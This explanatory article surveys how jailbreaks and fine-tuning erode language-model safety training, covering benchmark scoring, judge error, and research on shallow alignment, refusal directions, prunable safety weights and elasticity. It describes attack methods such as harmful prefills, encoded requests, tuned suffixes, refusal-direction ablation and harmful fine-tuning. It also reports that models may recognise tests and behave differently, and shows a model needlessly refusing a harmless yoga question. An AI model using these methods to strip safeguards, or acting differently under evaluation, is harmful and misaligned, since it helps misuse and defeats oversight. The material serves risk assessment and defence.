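# How jailbreaking and fine-tuning weaken an AI model's safety, and how risk assessments can allow for it

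## Safety training, safety scores and what the scores leave out

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to fit a huge body of text. After this first stage, the model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a poison. Developers therefore add a second stage, safety training, in which they give the model examples of good answers or reward the answers that raters prefer, until it refuses harmful requests and otherwise behaves as they intend. Safety training makes a refusal the likely continuation of a harmful request and the harmful answer unlikely, but the knowledge behind that answer mostly stays in the weights.

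People can undo the effects of safety training in two ways. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. It changes the wording of the request or the conversation leading up to it, but not the model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, which changes the weights. Malicious fine-tuning is done to remove the model's refusals or add harmful abilities. Most fine-tuning is benign, as when a hospital trains a model on its own discharge letters so that it writes better ones, but this can still weaken the refusals.

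Whether an outsider can fine-tune a model, or only try to jailbreak it, depends on how the developer releases it. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so they can always try a jailbreak but can fine-tune only if the developer offers that. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and change it. The type of release also affects how effective system-level safeguards are. These are protections outside the weights, such as input and output filters or account monitoring. A developer can put filters around a closed model and fix them when someone finds a way past them, but a person running a downloaded copy can leave the filters off. *Security Stress Test*, an analysis of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the site of the research group FAR.AI, notes that the developer also can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

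Safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks, according to the *Second key update*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of an international review of the evidence. Measuring how fragile they are requires safety scores from before and after an attack.

### From a list of requests to a number

Suppose a tester wants to know how safely a model handles biology. She writes a fixed list of 100 harmful requests, sends each one to the model and stores the answers. A judge, who may be a person but is usually a second language model with written instructions, reads each request together with its answer and applies a rule: 1 if the answer is safe, 0 if it is not. The list and the rule together make up a safety benchmark. The safety score S is the average of the verdicts,

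S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where n is the number of requests and each s is a 0 or a 1.

Suppose the model refuses 74 of the 100 requests. It answers another 6 with harmless generalities, such as why the law restricts a certain material. It tries to help with 3 but gets the science wrong, and it gives real help with the remaining 17. If only useful harmful content counts as unsafe, S is 0.83. If any attempt to help counts as unsafe, the 3 incorrect answers do too, and S is 0.80. If only a clear refusal counts as safe, S is 0.74. The same answers can therefore produce scores nine percentage points apart, depending on a scoring rule that readers of a league table seldom look up.

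Safety scores also have sampling error. If a model scores 0.83 on 100 requests, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.90. With the same score on 3,000 requests, the interval would be roughly 0.82 to 0.84.

If a safety test contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The index addresses this problem by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. Its score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment.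 This makes the verdicts easier to defend, but it also means that a high score covers less than the word "safety" suggests.

### Two benchmarks of dangerous science

An unsafe answer could do the most damage in biology and chemistry, but these fields are hard to test because many dangerous requests don't look dangerous to a layman. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this difficulty with 3,000 test requests, 500 each in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The team started with terms that government, United Nations and other documents list as hazardous, and looked up technical synonyms in reference databases. They put the terms into request templates, some from an older benchmark and some of their own, and had a language model rewrite the results for variety.

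The team then filtered the candidate requests by having three small open-weight models answer each one. If none of them produced anything harmful across several versions of a request about a given term, the team's rule was to leave it out. The team reasoned that stronger models would either refuse such a request too or not know the answer. This is sensible if the goal is a test that separates models from each other. But the resulting list leans towards requests that have already got past at least one model's safety training, so a score of 0.80 on it does not mean that a model would refuse 80% of the harmful requests it receives in use.

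The researchers report a policy violation rate, the share of answers that the judge marks as breaking a written policy, and S is 1 minus that rate. They ran 26 models from the main American and Chinese developers. A selection, converted to safety scores:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Pharmacology | All six fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
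| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Grok-3 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On the biology requests, 7 of the 26 models scored above 0.80, all of them from OpenAI or Anthropic, while 6 scored below 0.20. Scores differ almost as much between subjects as between models. GPT-5 scores well in biology and chemistry but answers about two in five of the pharmacology requests. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to earlier benchmarks, which covered pharmacology less well than biology and chemistry and so gave developers less to train against. If they are right, a good score in one field partly reflects which tests the developer expected. GPT-4.1's results fit this explanation. Its violation rate can be as low as zero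 on AdvBench, an older list of plainly worded harmful requests, but is 50% on SOSBench (though a different judge marked the AdvBench answers).

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now out of date. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a platform that tracks such scores over time. According to the headline of its report for the first quarter of 2026, as listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, misuse safeguards are improving while safety against loss of control stagnates. According to an August post, published after the launch of a second version of the platform, "risk indices" have risen severalfold. Both can be true, because a risk index combines a safety score with a capability score and can rise when only capability increases. The new version of the platform may also measure differently.

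*SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) contains some 70,000 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, nearly all of which test what a model knows. Less than half a percent of them, 297 in total, are harmful biology questions. These belong to a level called "discernment", a name that can mislead because the level also includes questions that test knowledge of laboratory safety rules and of whether a protein is toxic. A model could improve on those other questions by learning more biology, without refusing anything it used to answer.

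The overall SciKnowEval result is also an average of rankings, because the tasks use measures that can't be added together. A model can rank first while answering half of the harmful questions, if the other models answered more. Anyone who wants a safety score from SciKnowEval has to compute the refusal rate on the 297 questions alone.

### What the average hides

The most basic difference between a safety test and an attack is that the tester fixes the list of requests in advance, while an attacker needs only one answer and can reword a request until the model gives it. The score is the share of the list that the model refuses. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a model with a score of 0.95, p is 0.05, and the chance that at least one of twenty tries succeeds is 64%. Real tries are not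 independent. A model that refuses a request firmly will probably refuse a near copy of it, which makes the formula overstate the attacker's chances, but the attacker also learns from each refusal, which makes the formula understate them. SOSBench takes one answer per request, for most models at a setting that always picks the likeliest next word, so it cannot detect a request that a model refuses nine times and answers the tenth.

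In a side experiment in the same paper, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.77 on a 300-request version of SOSBench without a jailbreak. With three ready-made jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, it scored 0.70, 0.72 and 0.81, so one of the attacks made it look safer. A fourth method, which spreads the request over several turns of a conversation, lowered the score from 0.75 in a new baseline run to 0.05. The mean score over the four attacks is 0.57, but this doesn't show how safe the model is in practice, because an attacker who knows about the fourth method will use it.

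A score also describes the model as its developer released it, in the set-up that the tester chose. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where any filters can raise the score, and runs open-weight models locally with no safety filter. These set-ups fairly reflect what a motivated user would face in each case. But because the index compares a model plus any filters with a model alone, it is weak evidence of which model had the better safety training.

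Other people then modify the open-weight models. Jiang and colleagues tested six models that specialise in science or medicine, and their overall scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.41. They suspect that extra training on scientific text made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, or that developers who started from a raw model added too little safety training afterwards. Their table shows that such models are unsafe, but not how much specialisation reduced their safety, because it doesn't compare them with the models they were built from.

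A safety score also depends on the judge that labels the model's answers. To choose one, the SOSBench team labelled about 1,200 answers from six models by hand, dropped those they were unsure about, and compared several automatic judges with their own labels. A judge that looked for stock refusal phrases agreed with the human labels 64% of the time, and OpenAI's moderation service agreed 44% of the time. The best judge, GPT-5 with a detailed policy, agreed 85% of the time, and Llama Guard, a small model built for this job, was less than half a percentage point lower. Even with the uncertain answers removed, the best judge disagreed with the human labels on about one answer in seven.

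In the example with 100 requests, suppose the judge marks 20 answers as harmful and 15 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. If all 15 mistakes are false alarms, only 5 answers were really harmful. If all 15 are misses, 35 were. The true score could then be anything from 0.65 to 0.95. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel and a flat refusal is easy to judge. The results support this, since the judge marked only 10.6% of the answers of Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning as violations, which could hardly happen if it raised a false alarm on 15% of safe answers. Still, the paper's margin for each overall score, about 0.01 either way, allows only for sampling error. Plausible judging errors would not erase a gap as large as the one between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but they may erase a gap of three or four points between models ranked next to each other.

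Judge error matters more once the purpose is to compare a model before and after an attack. Let v be the true share of harmful answers, m the share of those that the judge misses, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured share is

v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f.

If m and f stay the same, the measured rise in v is the true rise multiplied by (1 − m − f), so the judge understates the damage. With both at 0.10, a true 50-point fall in safety would appear as a 40-point fall. But m and f may well change, because a jailbreak often alters the style or format of the answers as well as their content, and a judge that is accurate on ordinary prose may do better or worse on the altered answers. The only real remedy is to check a sample of answers by hand from before and after the attack, which is tedious.

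An average safety score also combines answers that are safe because the model refused with answers that are safe because it lacked the knowledge to do harm. To separate them, Jiang and colleagues asked five models whether they had the knowledge to answer harmless questions about the same scientific terms. For most of the safe answers, the model reported that it did. These self-reports are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, most of the measured safety comes from refusals, which are what jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning target. Safety that comes from missing knowledge is less likely to be defeated by rewording a request, but it gives no protection against someone who adds that knowledge through fine-tuning.

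Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of the report of the same name backed by over 30 countries, lists among its critical findings that models are learning to tell safety evaluations from real deployment, and that this undermines the testing. A refusal benchmark looks easy to recognise because it is a series of blunt harmful requests with no earlier conversation or surrounding task. The natural worry is that the model behaves more safely when it recognises the test, which makes the score too high. The score could in principle be too low instead, if the model treats the request as an exercise with nothing at stake. The size of the effect is hard to measure because that takes a second test that the model does not recognise.

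A risk assessment that allows for attacks therefore has to distinguish three quantities. The first is measured safety, S, the ordinary benchmark score of the model as shipped. The second is safety under jailbreaking, S_J, the score on the same requests, with the same judge and the same weights, after someone has applied a jailbreak. If every unsafe answer counts as a success for the attacker, the attack success rate is 1 − S_J. For o4-mini under the conversational attack, S is 0.75 and S_J is 0.05. S_J means little unless the attack is named, and where a tester has tried several attacks, the lowest S_J is the one to plan for. A composite score can blur the distinction between S and S_J. The Artificial Analysis index, for example, combines results with and without common adversarial techniques into one number.

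The third is safety after fine-tuning, S_F, which is the score once someone has trained the model further. Interpreting it requires knowing what data they used and whether they meant to weaken the model's safety. Both S_J and S_F are forms of residual safety, the safety left after an attack. For a closed model that nobody outside the company can fine-tune, S_F matters mainly if the weights leak. For an open-weight model, S_F applies from release, and the developer cannot raise it in copies that people already have.

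## Why refusal is easy to undo: what safety training changes inside a model

Attacks usually lower a model's safety score, and researchers have several explanations. These concern the aims and coverage of safety training, the words that it changes, the parts of the model that produce a refusal, and the size of the datasets. None of them is settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons safeguards fail under some jailbreaks as still insufficiently understood. Most experiments on the inside of a model also used small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, because outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights.

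### Competing goals and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely clash in normal use, but an attacker can write a request that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very unlikely in ordinary text. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training, the first stage of training, covers far more than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow instructions in forms that safety training never included, such as a rare language or a code, without learning to refuse harmful requests in those forms.

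The team tried 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and labelled the answers by hand. Their 32 harmful requests came from the developers' red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. When the team sent the requests unaltered, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one and Claude to none. The best combination of methods worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude, and for every request at least one method worked on each model. The team then tested 317 more requests that neither model would answer when asked plainly. At least one of the three best attacks worked on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

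High success rates show that the models were weak, but comparisons in which the team changed one part of an attack are better evidence of why. One attack told GPT-4 to begin its answer with a phrase that a refusal would rarely follow. It worked on 7 of 32 requests (22%), compared with 2 (6%) when the phrase was a neutral greeting. Another attack ruled out the usual wording of refusals. It worked on 8 requests (25%), but on none when the team reversed the attack's rules. With so few requests, the first difference could be due to chance, but the second is hard to attribute to chance.

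The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing a larger and a smaller model. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt wrote requests in a standard text encoding that turns words into strings of unrelated characters. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, but 91% of its answers were too muddled to label because it could not read the encoding well enough. The smaller model was safer here only because it was less capable. The researchers conclude that larger models will bring new safety gaps unless safety training keeps up with their abilities.

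They don't expect scale to cure competing objectives either, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. GPT-4 builds on a published OpenAI method whose objective has roughly this form:

(score from raters) − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text),

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The last two terms keep the model fluent and useful, but they also mean that the developer is trading safety against something else throughout safety training.

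The main limit of this work is that the team could not see the models' weights or training data, so their confirmation is indirect, as they acknowledge. For instance, nobody outside the companies could check whether the safety data lacked encoded requests. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and there is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. But it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to react to the form of the attack more than to the request.

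*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation again by combining attacks that a model resists one at a time, and reports support for it. This evidence is weaker than that from the encoding test, because a combined attack may also add instructions that conflict with refusing, which would also make it a case of competing objectives.

### Safety in the first few words

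A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and they call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening).

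Suppose safety training cuts the probability that a model gets past the opening of a harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.001, but leaves the probability that it then completes the answer at 0.9. The overall probability of a complete harmful answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, so the model will look very safe in a test. But if anything gets it past the opening, it will still complete the harmful answer nine times in ten.

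Safety training can get most of its effect by making a model likely to open with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and it began with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. They also tested base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers began its answer with a short refusal, the rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The Gemma 7B base model's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help.

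To see whether it does so in practice, the team measured how far the safety-trained model and its base model disagree at each position in a harmful answer. Let x be the request and y the harmful answer. At position k, both models have the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and each gives a probability to every possible next token w. The per-token divergence is

D_k = Σ_w P_safe(w) × ln[P_safe(w) / P_base(w)],

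where both probabilities are conditional on x and the tokens so far. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero when the models agree exactly. As an illustration, suppose only two tokens are possible, one leading to a refusal and one to a harmful answer. If the base model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.05 and the safety-trained model gives it 0.95, D is 2.65. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.60, D is 0.005.

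For both the Llama and Gemma models, D_k is high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts its next token much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues think this follows from how developers do safety training. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. When training rewards or penalises the model's own answers, nearly all of those answers already start with a refusal, so training rarely penalises what the model would do after a harmful start. The penalty on distance from the earlier model probably adds to the effect, because a change to a few tokens incurs a smaller penalty than a change to all of them.

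If this account is right, a model should be vulnerable to any jailbreak that gets it past the opening of its answer. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. Much of the remaining 43% may not be due to safety training, because the base model also answered safely about 31% of the time without any help.

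Safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer should also be easy to undo by fine-tuning. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers and measured the error at each token position. The error was largest on the first few tokens, because safety training had made those tokens very improbable, and the model's probabilities also changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

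How shallow the effect is depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that a standard method somewhat suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, and that a staged method suppresses them 2.7 times as much. Qi and colleagues also trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. The model resisted several jailbreaks much better but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, which suggests that shallowness explains more of the loss of safety under jailbreaking than under fine-tuning.

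### A single direction and a small share of the weights

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that produce a refusal. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and test whether a concept corresponds to a direction in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they found a direction by taking the difference between its average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models answered many harmful requests that they had refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example,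 declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results show that the direction helps cause refusals and doesn't merely accompany them.

Refusal may depend on more than a single direction, though. On a set of 159 harmful requests, suppressing the direction raised the attack success rate of the 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 7.0% to 79.2%. For the largest Llama 2 model, the rate rose only from 0 to 4.4% when the developer's default instructions preceded each request, but reached 62.9% without them. Something other than this direction could still make that model refuse when the instructions called for it. Arditi and colleagues also say they don't know what the direction means. It may stand for harm or danger and lead to refusal only indirectly.

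*Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found whole families of directions, rather than just one, that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing an unsafe request and refusing one that lacks information. Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. The directions may therefore act as a single control. If so, the concern that refusal is easy to undo still applies, because refusal still depends on a small part of what the model computes.

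Arditi and colleagues link this finding to jailbreaks by studying one type of attack, a string of apparently meaningless characters that a computer search has tuned to prevent refusals. They tested one such string on the smallest Qwen model with 128 harmful requests. The refusal direction was strong for the requests alone and stayed strong when a random string of the same length was added after them. Adding the tuned string instead reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. The team also examined the attention heads that contribute most to the direction; attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. With the tuned string, these heads drew less on the harmful request and more on the string. This explains how an input can lower refusal without changing the weights, but so far the evidence comes from one string and one small model.

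Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that refusal depends on in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks, then picked out those that mattered for refusal but not much for ordinary tasks. When they disabled these weights, about 3% of the total, the 7-billion-weight model went from refusing all the harmful requests it was given to refusing fewer than 10% of them.

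They describe the loss in the model's other abilities as mild because its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.50. The loss is larger than it sounds, because half of these tests offer two choices and half usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.38. A fall to 0.50 would therefore remove roughly two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. A second method, which splits the weights into simpler components, gives better support for a separate safety region, because it left accuracy at 0.58 while the share of requests that the model failed to refuse rose to 71%.

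Wei, Huang and colleagues mostly failed to protect a model's refusals by freezing the weights that scored highest for safety during fine-tuning, which ought to work if refusals depend on a small set of weights. They fine-tuned the smaller model on ordinary instructions. After 100 examples, it failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests, whether they froze none of the weights or 48% of them. Freezing 67% lowered the figure only to 89%. It helped more with just 10 examples, lowering the figure from 53% to 23%. The team suspects that fine-tuning creates new routes through the model that bypass the old refusal mechanism and leave it intact.

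This is evidence against the simplest version of the account, in which fine-tuning works by damaging the safety region. But the team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. That scoring method did poorly in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

### Detecting harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues found that a tuned string nearly erased the refusal direction, whereas Zou and colleagues had earlier found that such strings barely changed a model's internal representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. According to the summary in *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for each and showed that the two have different effects. Under some jailbreaks, the model no longer refuses even though its activations still mark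 the request as harmful.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a simple classifier, reading a model's activations partway through a harmful answer, gets only a weak signal of harm at the answer's ordinary words. But if the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted, the activations at that marker distinguish harmful from harmless text, and do so more clearly the further the answer has gone. This qualifies the account of Qi and colleagues, since safety training may affect the choice of words only near the start of an answer while the information needed for a refusal keeps building up.

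In reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, refusal can fail at a different point. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trains a classifier to score, from the activations at each token, how close a model is to refusing. In many poorly aligned reasoning models, the score for a harmful request stays high through the working, then drops sharply at the last few tokens before the answer begins. The study traces part of the drop to a small number of attention heads, which fits the idea that few components control refusal. The timing of the drop fits less well with the idea that a model's opening words decide whether it refuses, because those words belong to the working and the drop comes at the end of it.

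These results come from models whose safety was weak to begin with, and a classifier's score is only an indirect measure of what the model will do. However, the study also changed the model's components directly, and this affected refusal. 1.7% of the usual safety data was enough to repair the models, which would be surprising if they had to learn from scratch which requests are harmful.

### Drifting back to the larger dataset

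In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training is fragile because pre-training uses vastly more text. They argue that further training pulls a model back towards what it learned in pre-training, which they call elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so its compression rate on a dataset measures how well it fits that dataset. Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the safety data and D₃ the data for later fine-tuning, with |D| for the size of each. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the model's compression rates on D₁ and D₂, adjusted so that one can compare them. The main theorem states that

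dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|.

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the fine-tuning set grows, the fit to the safety data changes about k times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times the size of the safety data, fine-tuning that reduces the fit to the pre-training data by one unit reduces the fit to the safety data by roughly 10,000 units. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. The same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

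The theorem assumes that D₁ is much larger than D₂ and that D₃ is much smaller than D₂. It also assumes that the datasets have nothing in common and that each follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers account for most of the probability. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption their main theoretical limitation.

The assumption that the model compresses all three datasets together is more doubtful, because developers train on them one after another and the latest data may have more influence than its size suggests. The formula also leaves out the content of the fine-tuning data, which clearly matters in practice. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples raised its attack success rate to nearly 90%, while the rate was 3.3% after fine-tuning on school maths problems.

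The team tested two consequences of the idea. For the first, they saved a model at three stages of fine-tuning and trained each stage on answers from another. Training a later stage on an earlier one's answers gave a lower error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2419 against 0.2439 for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on safety data. The error might also have been lower partly because the earlier stage's answers were easier to predict.

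The other test bears more directly on safety. The team trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster, and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off. Safety also fell more steeply at first in larger models (the team compared three sizes, up to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pre-training. These models are far too small to show what happens in a frontier model, and the team says it did not follow elasticity through a full cycle of pre-training and safety training.

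Fine-tuning on harmful examples seems to teach a model to comply, as well as letting it spring back to its state before safety training. If it only let the model spring back, the model's harmfulness should settle near that of the base model. But in tests by Qi and colleagues, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, whereas the safety-trained version reached 87.9% after six updates on harmful examples. The comparison is rough, because a base model isn't built to answer requests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, where fine-tuning the newer Qwen3-8B on ordinary data moved its weights steadily towards a harmful state without moving them back along the direction of safety training.

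### Which attacks each account predicts

| Account | Jailbreaks | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation | Succeed where goals conflict or safety training has gaps | No clear prediction |
| Shallow alignment | Succeed once a harmful answer has begun | Removes safety quickly, mainly through the first few tokens |
| Single direction or sparse weights | Succeed if the input weakens the refusal signal | Removes safety by changing a few parts, though freezing them barely helps |
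| Elasticity | No clear prediction | Removes safety quickly, and faster after more pre-training |

The accounts have different implications for a developer considering more safety training. If jailbreaks exploit gaps in coverage, training on a wider range of requests should close some of them and raise S_J, the safety score under jailbreaking. If elasticity is right, the same training may not improve S_F, the score after fine-tuning, and could make safety fall more steeply during fine-tuning. Both accounts may be true, since they concern different attacks. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to recover from harmful openings roughly fit this pattern, resisting jailbreaks much better than it resisted harmful fine-tuning. An improvement in S_J is therefore weak evidence of an improvement in S_F, and an assessor who needs both scores has to measure both.

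Both accounts suggest that larger models could be harder to keep safe. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt expect scale to open new gaps for jailbreaks, and Ji and colleagues expect it to strengthen a model's tendency to revert to its pre-trained behaviour. Neither claim has been properly tested on the largest current models. Developers have also had years since GPT-4 to widen their safety training, which could offset the new gaps.

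### Suppressed and absent capability

All four accounts assume that the model still has the harmful capability and that safety training has only suppressed it. A capability is absent if the weights don't hold the knowledge or skill it requires.

The clearest sign of suppression is that little else changes when refusals disappear. Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on their models before and after blocking the refusal direction. The largest Llama 3 model's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school maths. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell more, from 61.8% to 59.5%, and the other models showed a similar drop. That test includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

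But these tests measure general ability, so they don't show that the model can give correct help with a dangerous task. Six updates on 100 examples can hardly teach a model much chemistry, which suggests that any accurate help it gives after fine-tuning draws on knowledge it already had. However, the success rates in that work count answers that a judge found harmful, whether or not the science was right. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt say only that jailbroken answers often appeared informative and accurate, and they call this anecdotal. The evidence that refusals are easy to suppress is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the model has accurate dangerous knowledge to give each time it refuses.

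Multiple-choice questions are one way to test for the knowledge separately. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the refusal-direction method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. As its title indicates, a model is less likely to refuse when it has to answer with a single letter. A tester can therefore use the answers to measure a model's knowledge of a subject it would refuse to explain. Picking the right letter is much easier than giving usable instructions, so a high score doesn't establish what an attacker would gain.

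GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with encoded requests is an example of an absent capability. Rewording a request couldn't produce a useful answer because the model couldn't read the encoding. This protected GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4 could read the encoding and so lacked that protection.

The distinction sets a lower limit on a model's safety score after an attack. Let a be the share of requests on a benchmark for which the model is able to give a harmful answer. If an attack removes every refusal and adds no new knowledge, the score can't drop below 1 − a. Suppose one model can answer all 100 requests on a list but refuses 90 of them, while another can answer only 20 and refuses 10 of those. Both have a safety score of 0.90, but without refusals the first could fall to 0 and the second only to 0.80. This limit holds if the judge counts only useful harmful content as unsafe. A judge that also penalises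 failed attempts could score the second model below 0.80.

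## Jailbreaking: how far safety falls when only the input changes

Many jailbreaks disguise a request, and a model that answers the disguised request may write something vague, wrong or off topic. A judge that checks only whether the model refused counts that answer as a successful attack, and so overstates how far safety has fallen.

### Scoring the usefulness of an answer

Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT benchmark (2024) to deal with this problem. It has 313 harmful requests, and a judge model decides whether each answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5, and the benchmark rescales them to between 0 and 1. The score for an answer is

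(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Suppose two jailbreaks each stop a model from refusing 80 of 100 requests. One produces detailed answers with an average rating of 0.9, and the other produces muddled answers with an average of 0.2. If the judge counts refusals alone, both have an attack success rate of 80%. Their StrongREJECT scores are 0.72 and 0.16.

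A judge can see that an answer is specific and sounds convincing without knowing whether the chemistry would work, so a wrong answer may be rated as highly as a correct one.

A detailed, correct answer may also be of little use to an attacker who could have found it elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, tries to allow for this in a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks that help with cyber-attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scheme rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, the range of attacks it helps with, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Capability gain matters most and limits the other ratings. It is zero if the attacker could do as well with existing tools. The scheme is open for comment until December 21, and the forum advises against relying on it before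 then.

Concordia AI's monitoring platform runs StrongREJECT with 31 jailbreak methods and reverses the scale, so 100 is safest. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80. These figures are old, and the platform's 2026 headline about improving misuse safeguards suggests scores have risen since.

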